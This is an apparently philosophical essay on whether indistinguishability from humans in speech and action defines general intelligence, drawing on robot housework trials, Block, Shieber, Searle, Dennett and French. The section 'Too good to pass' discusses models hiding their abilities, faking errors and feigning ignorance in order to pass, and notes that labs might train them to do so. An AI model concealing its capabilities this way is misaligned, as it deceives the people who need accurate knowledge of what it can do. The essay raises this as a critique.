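Descartes expected a machine with a separate arrangement of organs for each action to fail when it met something new. Physical Intelligence's task-specific versions resemble that machine, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they all started from one model that had already learned from many robots and jobs. When the company gave the same extra training to a model without that background, the model never succeeded at any of the tasks. Some of the skill was therefore general, but the tasks don't show how much, since the robot had practised all of them.

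### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Two companies published results in 2026 that address this objection more directly, because their robots worked in homes where nobody had collected training data.

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 such homes. The robots picked up toys, folded towels and made beds, and the toys, towels and bedding were also new to them. Under the rules reported in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), a robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with up to a minute for each, or fold each towel within three minutes so that its corners almost met. Partly finished tasks earned no credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to intervene for safety.

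Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts (56%). A version not pretrained on Figure's large collection of videos of people succeeded about 8% of the time. Both versions had the same task-specific training, so most of the ability to cope with new homes apparently came from the videos.

智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes demonstration videos in which a robot tidied a living room in about a minute and a half. When it failed to grasp the last object, it tried again from another angle. Folding four towels took more than five minutes.

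Sunday's robot, Memo, has a much higher success rate at a narrower job, folding and stacking garments in unfamiliar homes. It succeeded in 778 of 785 autonomous attempts, or 99.1%. The garments started in baskets or crumpled piles and ranged from extra-extra-small to 8XL. Sunday excluded socks and underwear, which people normally pair or sort instead of folding.

The gap between 56% and 99.1% comes partly from the scoring. Sunday counted each garment separately, while a Figure robot failed the whole attempt if it dropped one toy and never recovered it. If 56% was the success rate for a room with 14 toys, and success with each toy was independent, the robot would have succeeded with about 96% of toys, since 0.96¹⁴ ≈ 0.56. By the same reasoning, Sunday's robot would have about an 83% chance of getting through a basket of 20 garments without a failure, which would take it about three-quarters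 of an hour.

Robots in workplaces have an easier environment and have run for longer. BMW used Figure's earlier robot, Figure 02, at a South Carolina factory for ten months, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Working behind safety barriers, the robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that another robot ran autonomously 92% of the time at a laundry business, and that one in a warehouse packed 165 items an hour. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports the startup Generalist's claim that its GEN-1 model performs a range of manual skills with 99% reliability.

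Robots already on sale to households are harder to assess, because people may be doing some of the work. 1X sells its NEO robot for $20,000 with basic autonomy, and owners can book a remote expert to supervise it through harder tasks. Maule warns in *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* that hidden people steer some supposedly autonomous home robots through the difficult parts. Remote help is a sensible way to sell a useful machine before it can do everything, but a chore that a remote operator completes provides evidence about the robot's body and the operator, and almost none about the model.

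The table therefore separates the results by how much human help the robots had.

| Robot or model | Job | Place | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure, Helix 2.5 | Tidying toys, folding towels, making beds | 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% of whole tasks | None in successful attempts |
| Sunday, ACT-2 | Folding clothes | Unfamiliar homes | 99.1% of garments | None |
| Physical Intelligence | Laundry | Laundry business | Autonomous 92% of the time | Some |
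| 1X, NEO | General housework | Customers' homes | – | Remote experts available |

Roberts wrote after the Beijing games that making tea in your own kitchen is still science fiction for a humanoid. After these results, that seems too pessimistic if it means that no robot could do it. It's more accurate as a claim about reliability, since the robots failed at almost half of the chores, which would be unacceptable in a housekeeper.

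### How close this comes to passing

The success rates give a rough idea of how easily an inspector could tell a robot's work from a person's. Assume that a person would always finish the job, that robots and people are equally common, and that the inspector knows only whether each job is complete. For one of Figure's household tasks, the total variation is 1 − 0.56 = 0.44, so the best possible judge would be right

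½ + 0.44/2 = 72%

of the time. After three independent tasks, the figure rises to about 91%. One garment from Sunday's robot would leave the judge at 50.5%, practically guessing, and a basket of 20 would raise this only to about 58%.

These estimates are crude. People sometimes fail at chores too, and some of Figure's robots may have failed because they ran out of time, a delay that an owner who came home hours later wouldn't notice. But an inspector who also checked the quality of the work, or watched it happen, would do better than the estimates suggest.

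Judged only by results, a robot may already pass for a person at folding shirts, but a day of ordinary housework would quickly expose it. If how the robot acts also counts, the only evidence for passing is button presses and the prepared routines in Barcelona. Machines are much further from meeting the "action" half of the definition than from passing in typed conversation. They are also further from meeting it than from passing in speech, where a listener can at least compare whole sentences from a machine with whole sentences from a person.

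Helix 02, Figure's previous model, ran a logistics operation autonomously for 200 hours, according to Infobae. But the run involved only one kind of job, and the model relied on data from the places where it would later work. Household jobs require a robot to remember a changing home. In WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks*, Alper Canberk of Sunday says that many robot models work well over short periods but have limited effective memory, which makes it hard even to carry a plate from the dining table to a dishwasher in another room. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented work on memory for tasks that last more than ten minutes.

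The definition's stricter reading requires one model to match a person in both speech and action, as Harnad's Total Turing Test does. HomeBody acts on spoken-style requests, including vague ones, but its makers didn't compare it with a person. The Barcelona experiment compared a robot with a person, but participants averaged less than 12 minutes each with the robot. No published test appears to have had judges live or work with a talking robot for several days and then say whether a person was controlling it.

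## Whether passing would show general intelligence

If a machine matched people in both speech and action, and careful judges confirmed it, the definition would count the machine as generally intelligent. Philosophers have mostly objected to this inference by imagining machines that behave as we do but work in the wrong way. A more practical worry is that judges can ask only a limited number of questions, so they might be wrong about how the machine would behave the rest of the time.

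### Block's lookup-table machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines the set of all strings of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the set is finite, though enormous. A large and clever team goes through it and keeps every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. To give that party a consistent personality, the team might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

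The machine needs only a simple search to reply. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds all the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. A version that needs less storage uses a tree, with one reply to each possible opening, a branch for everything the judge might say next, one reply to each of those, and so on.

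The machine replies sensibly to whatever the judge says, because its programmers thought of the replies beforehand. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it first. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that no behavioural capacity is enough for intelligence, because how a system produces its behaviour also matters.

In Block's view, a machine doesn't have to work as we do to be intelligent. He agrees that Martians who behaved like us would be intelligent even if their minds processed information very differently, and that a machine could have intelligence of its own if its makers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems. He claims only that some kinds of processing are too simple to count as intelligent, and he admits he can't say exactly what the richer kinds have in common.

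Some critics dispute the example itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One possible sign is that the machine couldn't discuss this morning's news. Block answers that the programmers could have the machine imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last 25 years, since being out of date isn't the same as being stupid. If the judge told Crusoe the news and asked for his opinion, a complete table would contain a sensible answer to that too.

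*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) proposes stricter rules for the thought experiment. The table must be exhaustive and can't rely on vaguely imagined tricks. Its makers also can't fill it by having sentient beings act out a response to every possible input, which rules out a table made by recording Aunt Bertha's replies. Block can accept this because he says the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident.

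### How big the table would be

The typical five-minute game in the American tests contained eight messages. Suppose that there are a million sensible versions of each message. A table of whole conversations would then need

(10⁶)⁸ = 10⁴⁸ entries.

The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say. If the judge goes first and sends four of the eight messages, the tree needs about (10⁶)⁴ = 10²⁴ replies. Both numbers grow very quickly with the length of the conversation. For the 22 messages of a typical 15-minute game, the tree would need 10⁶⁶ entries and the table 10¹³², which is more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour of conversation.

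Block thinks the same method could produce an unintelligent robot that acts like a person in every situation. Our concept of intelligence allows for a creature whose senses work in separate steps, such as a Martian whose eyes produce grids of black and white dots. Only a finite number of sequences of these grids are possible in a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a suitable movement for each.

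This table would be far larger than the one for conversation. A grid of only 10 by 10 dots has 2¹⁰⁰ possible pictures, or about 10³⁰, so a single image would need more entries than the tree for an eight-message chat. Most of those pictures would be visual noise that no robot would see in a kitchen, but even if only ten things could happen in each tenth of a second, a minute of housework would need 10⁶⁰⁰ branches.

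Block does not think these numbers weaken his argument, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is* and only needs the machine to be logically possible. He also doesn't need to offer a better definition of intelligence. If a definition of "life" implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a replacement.

### Shieber's reply

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block is right in principle, but argues that we would hardly have to weaken the claim that passing shows intelligence to escape the objection.

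Shieber takes as his model the interactive proof, a method from computer science in which one party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions. Suppose I claim to know that two very large networks have different structures. You secretly pick one, scramble the positions of its points and ask me which it was. If the structures differ and I can tell them apart, I will always be right. If they are the same, I can only guess, and my chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. Adding rounds makes the chance of error as small as you like, but unlike an ordinary proof, it never rules out error completely.

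A Turing test can work similarly. Shieber suggests that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in, say, at least half of all possible conversations. Suppose that we pick k conversations at random and it responds sensibly in more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity would do so well is less than

e^(−k/16)

which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. This also deals with monkeys at typewriters, who might produce one good conversation by luck but wouldn't keep doing it.

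A lookup table that covers half of all possible conversations has to double in size whenever the judge's side of the conversation grows by one bit of information. Shieber generously assumes that the part of the universe that could affect us can store 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of that size would run out after about

log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 664 bits

from the judge. English carries roughly five bits per word, so this is about 130 words, which take less than a minute to say. In a later calculation, Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, got 37 seconds, or 27 after allowing for the time that signals need to cross such a huge machine. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

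Block had suggested that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, which would let his machine's tapes fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that physics limits how much information a region can hold, however finely its matter divides. Disputing the estimate of how much the universe can hold makes little difference. If it could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the judge would still need only about 800 words.

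We can apply the same formula to LLaMa-3.1-405B, which roughly matched people in the five-minute games. Its 405 billion adjustable numbers, at 16 bits each, take up about 6.5 × 10¹² bits. The base-2 logarithm of that is about 43, so a complete table of that size could cover only about nine words from the judge. LLaMa may well repeat memorised phrases, but it can't be using a complete table to hold a conversation.

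In Descartes's terms, the lookup table has a separate organ for every occasion, and Shieber has calculated that there isn't room for them all. But his calculation rules out only machines that never use the same mechanism for more than one situation.

Shieber's argument has two limits. First, his calculation assumes that the judge picks at random from all possible conversations, whereas real judges mostly make small talk. A machine that had memorised a great deal of small talk might do well with them, though Shieber points out that judges can also choose each question in light of earlier answers, which can expose such a machine much faster than random sampling. Second, he rules out only pure memorisation. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest number of stored conversation trees with tricks like ELIZA's. It might do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble.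 Shieber acknowledges that some other argument against the Turing test might succeed where Block's fails.

### What is left of Block's point

If passing is only evidence of intelligence, Shieber's reply seems good enough. Anyone judging a machine by a month of housework, including a forecaster or a court, could ignore the possibility that it contains a lookup table larger than the universe.

But a definition has to hold in imagined cases too, and Block's machine remains a counterexample there. One could amend the definition to exclude any system whose storage needs grow exponentially with the length of the test. Block responds that this is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adopts it has accepted his conclusion.

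He also argues that the amendment might not exclude enough. A computer could behave like you without storing every conversation in advance, by storing the state of your neurons and calculating how they would respond to each question. In 1981 Block suggested that this machine might not be intelligent either, but he has since told Shieber that the suggestion goes too far. That seems right, because it is much harder to see why a working simulation of a brain isn't thinking than why a lookup table isn't.

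Another option is to accept that the table *is* generally intelligent. Block uses "intelligence" to mean something like the possession of thought or reason. People who talk about AGI often mean only a range of abilities, and by stipulation the table has those abilities, at least until its time runs out. The counterexample isn't very damaging for them, but they have to give up part of the ordinary meaning of the word, because most of us wouldn't call somebody intelligent for reading out another person's answers.

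Cheats of that sort are also easy to build. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant because he copies each one's moves against the other, so that they are really playing each other. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same in two simultaneous Turing tests by passing each judge's messages to the other. Unlike the lookup table, this is a practical problem for anyone who runs a test. The equivalent for a robot is a hidden operator. Cutting the candidate off from outside help solves the problem, because the program then has no messages to pass on.

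### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running the right program is not enough to understand something. He focuses on a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could infer that he didn't, although the story doesn't include that detail.

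Searle imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. He uses an English rulebook to choose which symbols to hand out in response to others, going only by their shapes. The people outside call some of the symbols he receives a story and others questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. With good enough rules, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

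A common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands. He answers that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares this to *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*. Hyde, the man following the rules, doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll, the process Hyde carries out, might if it met certain other conditions. Searle finds this absurd, but his argument needs more than that, because something can be true of a process without being true of the person who carries it out. The dispute seems to end in a standoff about what understanding is.

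The robot reply is more relevant to a definition that includes physical action. Its proponents argue that Schank's program lacks understanding because it only exchanges symbols, and that we should put the computer in a robot that can see, walk and hammer nails. Searle first responds that they have already conceded that thinking involves more than manipulating symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from its camera and some of those he sends out move its arms and legs. He doesn't know this and is still just following the rulebook. He can't see what the robot sees and doesn't intend to move its arm, so he concludes that the camera and motors have added no understanding.

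Searle still accepts that behaviour can be good evidence of a mind. If a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations and we knew nothing more about it, he says, it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to suppose that it had mental states. We would abandon that view if we discovered a man inside shuffling symbols. Searle thinks we should also abandon it if we discovered that a program fully explains the behaviour, which is a much more controversial claim.

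Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If you gave it the Chinese instructions from a medicine bottle and asked in Chinese for the right dose, you would get the right dose. His argument therefore gives no reason to expect a machine that lacks understanding in his sense to fail at any task, and if it did fail where people succeed, a judge could detect the difference. The argument is an objection to the definition only for people who think that general intelligence includes such understanding.

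### A pass as evidence

The remaining objections are about whether a machine that passed a test has the range of abilities it seemed to have. The philosopher Keith Gunderson thought that a successful machine would have shown only one skill, playing the imitation game, whereas thinking is a very broad concept. According to *The Turing Test: the first 50 years* (French, 2000), the philosopher John Stevenson later replied that playing the game well would require "a very large range of other properties". Who is right depends on the questions that judges ask.

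James Moor held that passing the test could provide good inductive evidence that a machine thinks, though later evidence could overturn that conclusion. Douglas Stalker objected that a pass is better explained by the machine following a particular computational procedure. Moor replied that the two explanations don't necessarily compete, which is surely correct in general. An account of a calculator's circuits explains how it adds without showing that it isn't adding. But some procedures, such as the lookup table, do undermine the explanation that the machine thinks.

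How strongly a pass indicates general intelligence depends largely on how often a machine without it would pass. Suppose that a generally intelligent machine would pass a certain test 80% of the time. If a machine without general intelligence would pass 40% of the time, a pass only doubles the odds that the machine being tested is generally intelligent. If a machine without general intelligence would pass 1% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by 80.

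The first Loebner contest, held in Boston in 1991, shows how a test can produce the weaker kind of evidence. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, explains that judges had to keep to one topic for each hidden partner and avoid "trickery or guile". The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", so its nonsense fit the topic. Five of the ten judges took it for a person. When Shieber asked its creator, Joseph Weintraub, how he would have exposed it, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, a tactic the rules didn't allow.

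Shieber calls this strategy "PARRY's finesse", after a program that imitated a paranoid patient. Psychiatrists couldn't tell transcripts of its conversations from those of real patients, probably because real paranoid patients also give irrelevant answers. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum joked that he had modeled infantile autism with a typewriter that had no computer attached and never responded. GPT-4.5's persona may have given it a milder form of the same advantage, since people don't expect long and careful answers from a shy young person.

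### Dennett's quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *Can Machines Think?* (2004, first published in 1985) that a test with unrestricted questions is very demanding even if it is short. Before he chaired the Loebner Prize committee, he also warned that restricting the judges' questions leads people to overestimate what computers can do.

Dennett compares the Turing test to a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, you can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that has them all will almost certainly have good hospitals, universities and transport too, so checking for a few things is a quick way to check for many others. Dennett likewise assumes that nothing could do well in a conversation with unrestricted questions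 unless it could also do indefinitely many other intelligent things. To explain why an unfamiliar joke is funny, for instance, you need to know what the characters want and believe, and what listeners would expect to happen.

The assumption is about what usually goes together, so it can fail when a candidate prepares for the test. A small town could hire some musicians and athletes, borrow a painting and find a cook, and we would learn nothing about its hospitals from the result. *The flawed Turing test*, a forum post, raises this worry about AI, suggesting that statistical methods and very large collections of data could produce "super-chatterbots" that only long and tedious questioning would expose. Its example of a narrow success is IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with only one of the skills of a truly intelligent being, answering the show's questions.

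Training on human text weakens Dennett's assumption in one respect. A model can learn from text how to answer questions about human experience, so these questions are no longer a good check of whether the respondent has lived a human life. The judges in the American games preferred such questions to tests of reasoning, so the language models' success there is weak evidence of the wider abilities Dennett had in mind.

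But unlike the small town, language models have also gained many of those wider abilities, through training on text. In the Generalized Turing Test, the models that were best at imitating others and detecting imitators also tended to do best on ordinary benchmarks. GPT Astra could plan a robot's work in a kitchen it had never seen. Dennett's assumption therefore seems reasonable for reasoning, planning and knowledge, if judges ask about things nobody has written down, such as a puzzle they made up that morning. It is much less reasonable for physical skill, because a chatbot that can explain in detail how to fold a towel may have no hands to fold one with, whereas a person who can explain it can almost always do it.

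### How we judge other people

Someone might object that these standards are unfair, since we never ask other people for so much evidence. Turing argued similarly that if the only way to know that a machine thinks is to *be* the machine, then we can't know that other people think either, which few of us are willing to accept. Harnad adds that in practice we all use some form of Turing test on one another.

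This is a good answer to anyone who says behaviour can never be evidence of a mind. But as Searle points out, it doesn't answer his main argument, which is about what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He also thinks we rely on more than behaviour, since we credit dogs and apes with mental states partly because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin like ours.

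The comparison with other people is even weaker as a guide to *abilities*. Five minutes of chat with a stranger would convince you that they can recognise a face, open a door and remember what they had for breakfast, even though you tested none of this. You know from long experience that people who can chat can usually do these other things. We have much less experience with machines, and what we have suggests that their abilities come in different combinations. It is therefore fair to test a machine on things we would take for granted in a person, even if we judge both by their behaviour.

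### What a body adds

Requiring physical action helps most against the suspicion that a machine has only learned to sound human. It is harder to imitate the result of a physical task without being able to do the task than to imitate talk about it. A persona may charm a judge, but it can't fix a leaking pipe. Robots can also learn by imitating people, but the videos that Figure's robots learned from helped them fold real towels in unfamiliar homes.

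Adding a body to the test does not answer Searle's objection, because he also considers a robot with his rulebook inside it. It does not answer Block's either, because his lookup table could in principle control a robot. But such a table would be even less feasible than one that only held a conversation, so passing would be stronger evidence of general intelligence.

Searle's argument is about whether a machine has a mind, not what it can do. Block questions whether capacity is all that we mean by "intelligence". Only the doubts about judges and their questions concern what a machine can do, and these are objections to particular tests more than to the definition. If a robot did a month of faultless housework and then couldn't cope with a power cut that any person would have managed, the judges would have been wrong to pass it. It never met the definition, because somebody could have told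 it from a human by cutting the power.

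## Intelligent systems the definition leaves out

The definition can also wrongly exclude a system that is generally intelligent but doesn't act like a person. Turing knew that a thinking machine might lose his imitation game, so he never made winning a requirement for thinking. The psychologist Robert French thought the problem was much worse than Turing realised. He argued that almost nothing except a human could pass, so failing would be almost no evidence that a system lacks intelligence.

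### Seagulls and heavy rocks

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) imagines an island where the only animals people have seen fly are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying, but each definition also covers something that doesn't fly. A thrown pebble moves through the air, smoke stays up for a long time, and penguins have wings and feathers. The philosophers settle for a test in which they track a seagull on one radar screen and a flying machine on another, and run any experiments they like. They certify that the machine flies only if they can never tell which is which.

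The Seagull Test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it also excludes helicopters, jets, bats, hummingbirds and maybe even seagulls from outside the Nordic region. French concludes that it only tests for flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull", and that Turing's test only detects intelligence as humans practise it.

The islanders can reply, as Turing could, that they wanted only a sufficient condition and draw no conclusion when a machine fails the test. Someone who offers indistinguishability as a *definition* can't reply this way. If the radar screens defined flying, a jet passing over the island wouldn't be flying. Hayes and Ford also compared AI with artificial flight, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig point out in their AI textbook that aeronautical engineers don't aim to build machines that fool pigeons.

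The comparison with flight is imperfect, because people disagree much more about what intelligence is than about what flight is. We can see that a jet flies without comparing it to a bird. French suggests that intelligence involves forming categories, learning new concepts and adapting old ones to new surroundings. If that is roughly right, a system could be very intelligent without behaving like a human.

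French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, imagines a committee of sports professors who certify people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock with their bare hands. Critics object that somebody might do it by a trick, so the committee raises the weight to 25 tonnes. Everyone now agrees that whoever passes must be strong, but nobody will ever pass. French is criticising Harnad and Schweizer for proposing harder versions of a test he already considered hopelessly hard.

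### Bread, lawns and ring fingers

French thinks typed conversation is already too hard because judges can ask what he calls subcognitive questions, which draw on the largely unconscious associations that people build up over a lifetime. A judge might ask whether freshly baked bread smells nicer than a freshly mowed lawn, or request ratings out of ten for how good pens are as weapons or how well the name "Flugly" would suit a film star, an accountant or a teddy bear. People can answer immediately, and those from the same culture mostly agree.

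Before the test, the judge puts a long list of these questions to a large random sample of people. Their answers form the "human subcognitive profile". The judge then gives both candidates the same list and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the profile. Reaction times can help too, since people recognise "butter" as a word faster when they have just seen "bread".

A judge can even test whether a candidate has a body by typing questions. French has the candidates press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers until the knuckles touch, and try to move the other fingers one at a time. A person who tries this finds that the ring fingers won't separate, but a machine without hands would need to work it out from a detailed theory of hand muscles or to have read French's paper.

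French doesn't think the rules could exclude such questions, because jokes, analogies and judgements about poetry depend on the same associations. He imagines a man who is ordinary except that his eyes are on his knees. The man would experience falling off a bicycle or wearing long trousers differently from other people, and his answers would reveal it, although nobody thinks intelligence depends on where a person's eyes are.

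French points out that many real people would also fail the test, including people from other cultures and people with disabilities. He can accept this because he only wants to show how hard the test is, but a definition of general intelligence that excluded these people would be absurd.

### Have language models proved French wrong?

French predicted that no machine could pass a rigorous test unless it had lived much as we do. He also claimed that the test measures humanness rather than intelligence in general. Later evidence has weakened his prediction but supported his claim about what the test measures.

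One challenge to the prediction came soon after French restated it in 2000. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, answered some of French's questions with a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. For the name "Flugly", Turney counted the pages where a word beginning with "Flu" appeared close to "actress" on pages that mentioned "glamorous", close to "accountant" on pages that mentioned "movie", and close to "bear" on pages that mentioned "teddy". This happened on 1 page in 12,216 for the actress, 4 in 21,682 for the accountant and 421 in 508,833 for the bear. On a scale from 1 to 10, these became ratings of 1, 2 and 10, which matched French's order. The same approach ranked coconut shells above radios, and radios above banana peels, as musical instruments.

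This is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula always turned the lowest rate into 1 and the highest into 10, so only the order and the middle rating came from the data. The one match for the actress was a page about a milk advertisement that contained the word "Fluid". A wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each got a plausible 5 for smell, but only because 5 was the default when the search found nothing. Still, Turney had seen a possibility that French overlooked, which is that people write down a lot of what they learn by smell and touch, and a machine can learn it from the text.

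Language models have taken this much further. The judges in Zhang and colleagues' tests could barely tell people's word associations from AI-generated ones, but they lacked the profile that French's judge would compare the answers with.

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) made a comparison closer to the one French had in mind by repeating two psychology experiments with 21 language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Participants in the original experiments had read abstract words and listed whatever properties or situations came to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into categories, such as emotions, social life and simple word associations. They then measured how closely the changes in this mix from word to word matched between models and people, with a correlation of 1 meaning a perfect match.

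The best model's correlation with people was only 0.37 in one experiment and 0.33 in the other, while two groups of people would correlate at 0.97 and 0.91. In the first experiment, the models' answers contained too many word associations and too few mentions of feelings. The models did much better when asked directly how strongly a word relates to colour, touch, emotion and so on, with the best reaching 0.76, against 0.89 for people. Models therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about what people associate with a word, but they don't mention the same things unprompted.

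The human figures are averages over groups, and a single person would match the group less closely. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, also compared models with individuals, although their models are now old. They had GPT-4 rate thousands of words and checked whether it agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found lower agreement on none of the seven dimensions that weren't tied to a particular sense or movement, two of the six dimensions for the senses, and three of the five for movements of parts of the body.

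French would expect that pattern from something without a body, but a body may not be the only remedy. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some human ratings substantially improved models' judgements about sensation and movement. The training gave the models more human answers to learn from, but no new experience of smelling or touching anything.

Models can also be too typical. Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026), in *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, compared the first word that people and models gave in response to a cue. For "beach", people gave 30 different answers, and 47% of them said "sand". Qwen, a mid-sized model, said "sand" every time in 100 attempts. One "sand" reveals nothing. But suppose that a judge tries ten words like "beach" and the candidate gives the most popular answer to all of them. The chance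 that a person would do this is about

0.47¹⁰ ≈ 0.0005

or 1 in 1,900. Making the models' output more random gave more varied answers, but less typical ones. Another clue, according to *The truth is no diaper* (2025), is that people often respond to a word with its opposite and models almost never do.

A well-prepared judge could therefore probably identify many models with French's method. That might change if the models were given a persona prompt, which helped so much in Jones and Bergen's games. Either way, the remaining differences look like habits that more training on human answers could reduce, which is much less than French's prediction requires.

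His claim about what the test measures has held up better. Chlapanis and colleagues found that larger and more capable models did not reliably produce more humanlike associations in the first experiment. If a model can get much better at mathematics and programming without its associations becoming any more humanlike, the test doesn't measure general intelligence.

### Too good to pass

A machine can also be distinguished from a human when it does something that no person could. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

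The next day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in a joint statement, reproduced in full in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning.

The proof is far too long for any human to check, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Reading its 17 million lines at one line a second, without sleeping, would take 197 days. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Alpöge worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. If they wrote all the lines in those weeks, they averaged almost five lines a second, day and night. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according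 to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Claude helped solve the most famous open problem in mathematics, and any judge who saw the output would know that a machine helped produce it. On the simplest reading of the definition, this contribution is a reason to deny that Claude is generally intelligent.

Because the definition says "can", a model qualifies if it is able to act in ways indistinguishable from a human's, even if it usually doesn't. To pass, a model like Claude would have to pause before answering and occasionally make arithmetic mistakes, as the hidden player does in Turing's sample dialogue. It would also have to act as if it knew much less about prime numbers.

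A test that a system passes by hiding its abilities partly measures how well it hides them. This takes skill, because the model has to know what people find hard and keep its pretense consistent, but it is only one skill among many. Two models that are equally good at everything else could get different verdicts because one is better at pretending. A model might also be able to pretend but refuse because its developers trained it to admit that it is an AI, and a judge couldn't tell this refusal from an inability.

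A model can also stop counting as generally intelligent under this definition because it has improved. Suppose a model does arithmetic about as well as a person and passes the test. If its developers then make its arithmetic perfect, but it never learns to fake mistakes, judges can identify it and it fails, even though it has lost no ability that anyone would want. A laboratory that used the definition as a target would therefore have a reason to train its models to hide their abilities, which would hinder anyone who needs to know what the models can do.

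### Which human

A machine may be too good or not good enough, depending on the person you compare it with. Suppose a robot stops a leak under a kitchen sink in 60% of attempts, and the judge learns only whether the leak stopped. If an average adult also succeeds 60% of the time, the judge can only guess, so the robot passes.

The same robot would soon fail if compared with a plumber who succeeds 98% of the time. The total variation is 0.38, so the best possible judge would be right 69% of the time after a single leak. The robot would also fail against a six-year-old who succeeds 2% of the time, because it is too good at plumbing to pass for the child. In that case, the best possible judge would be right 79% of the time.

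"Any human" is a poor choice of words because it has two very different meanings. If the robot only has to be indistinguishable from *some* human, it can be bad at plumbing and still pass, because some people are equally bad at it. Even a machine that did nothing would pass, since some people would also do nothing. If the robot has to match whatever any human can do, it needs to equal the best plumber, the best surgeon and Einstein.

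Many definitions of AGI, often apparently by accident, require a system to match the best human in every field. No person meets this standard, since nobody is world-class at everything. People are our main example of general intelligence, so a definition that excludes them is flawed. Some people in the online debate about AGI object that the standard excludes most of humanity. They would set the threshold no higher than an average person, and would use "superintelligence" for a system that meets the higher standard.

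Others reply that an average person is the wrong standard, because the hopes and fears about AGI have always concerned work that most people can't do, such as making scientific discoveries. That is a good reason to pay attention to the higher threshold, but not to deny that the lower one counts as general intelligence, especially in a definition that compares a model with "a human".

An average adult seems the best reference human, if the person and the machine are both given the same month of training. Most adults around the world don't know the rules of chess, but they could learn to play a reasonable game in that time. The training period would avoid rewarding a model merely for what it already knows, and it would test whether both can learn something unfamiliar, which is a large part of what people mean by "general".

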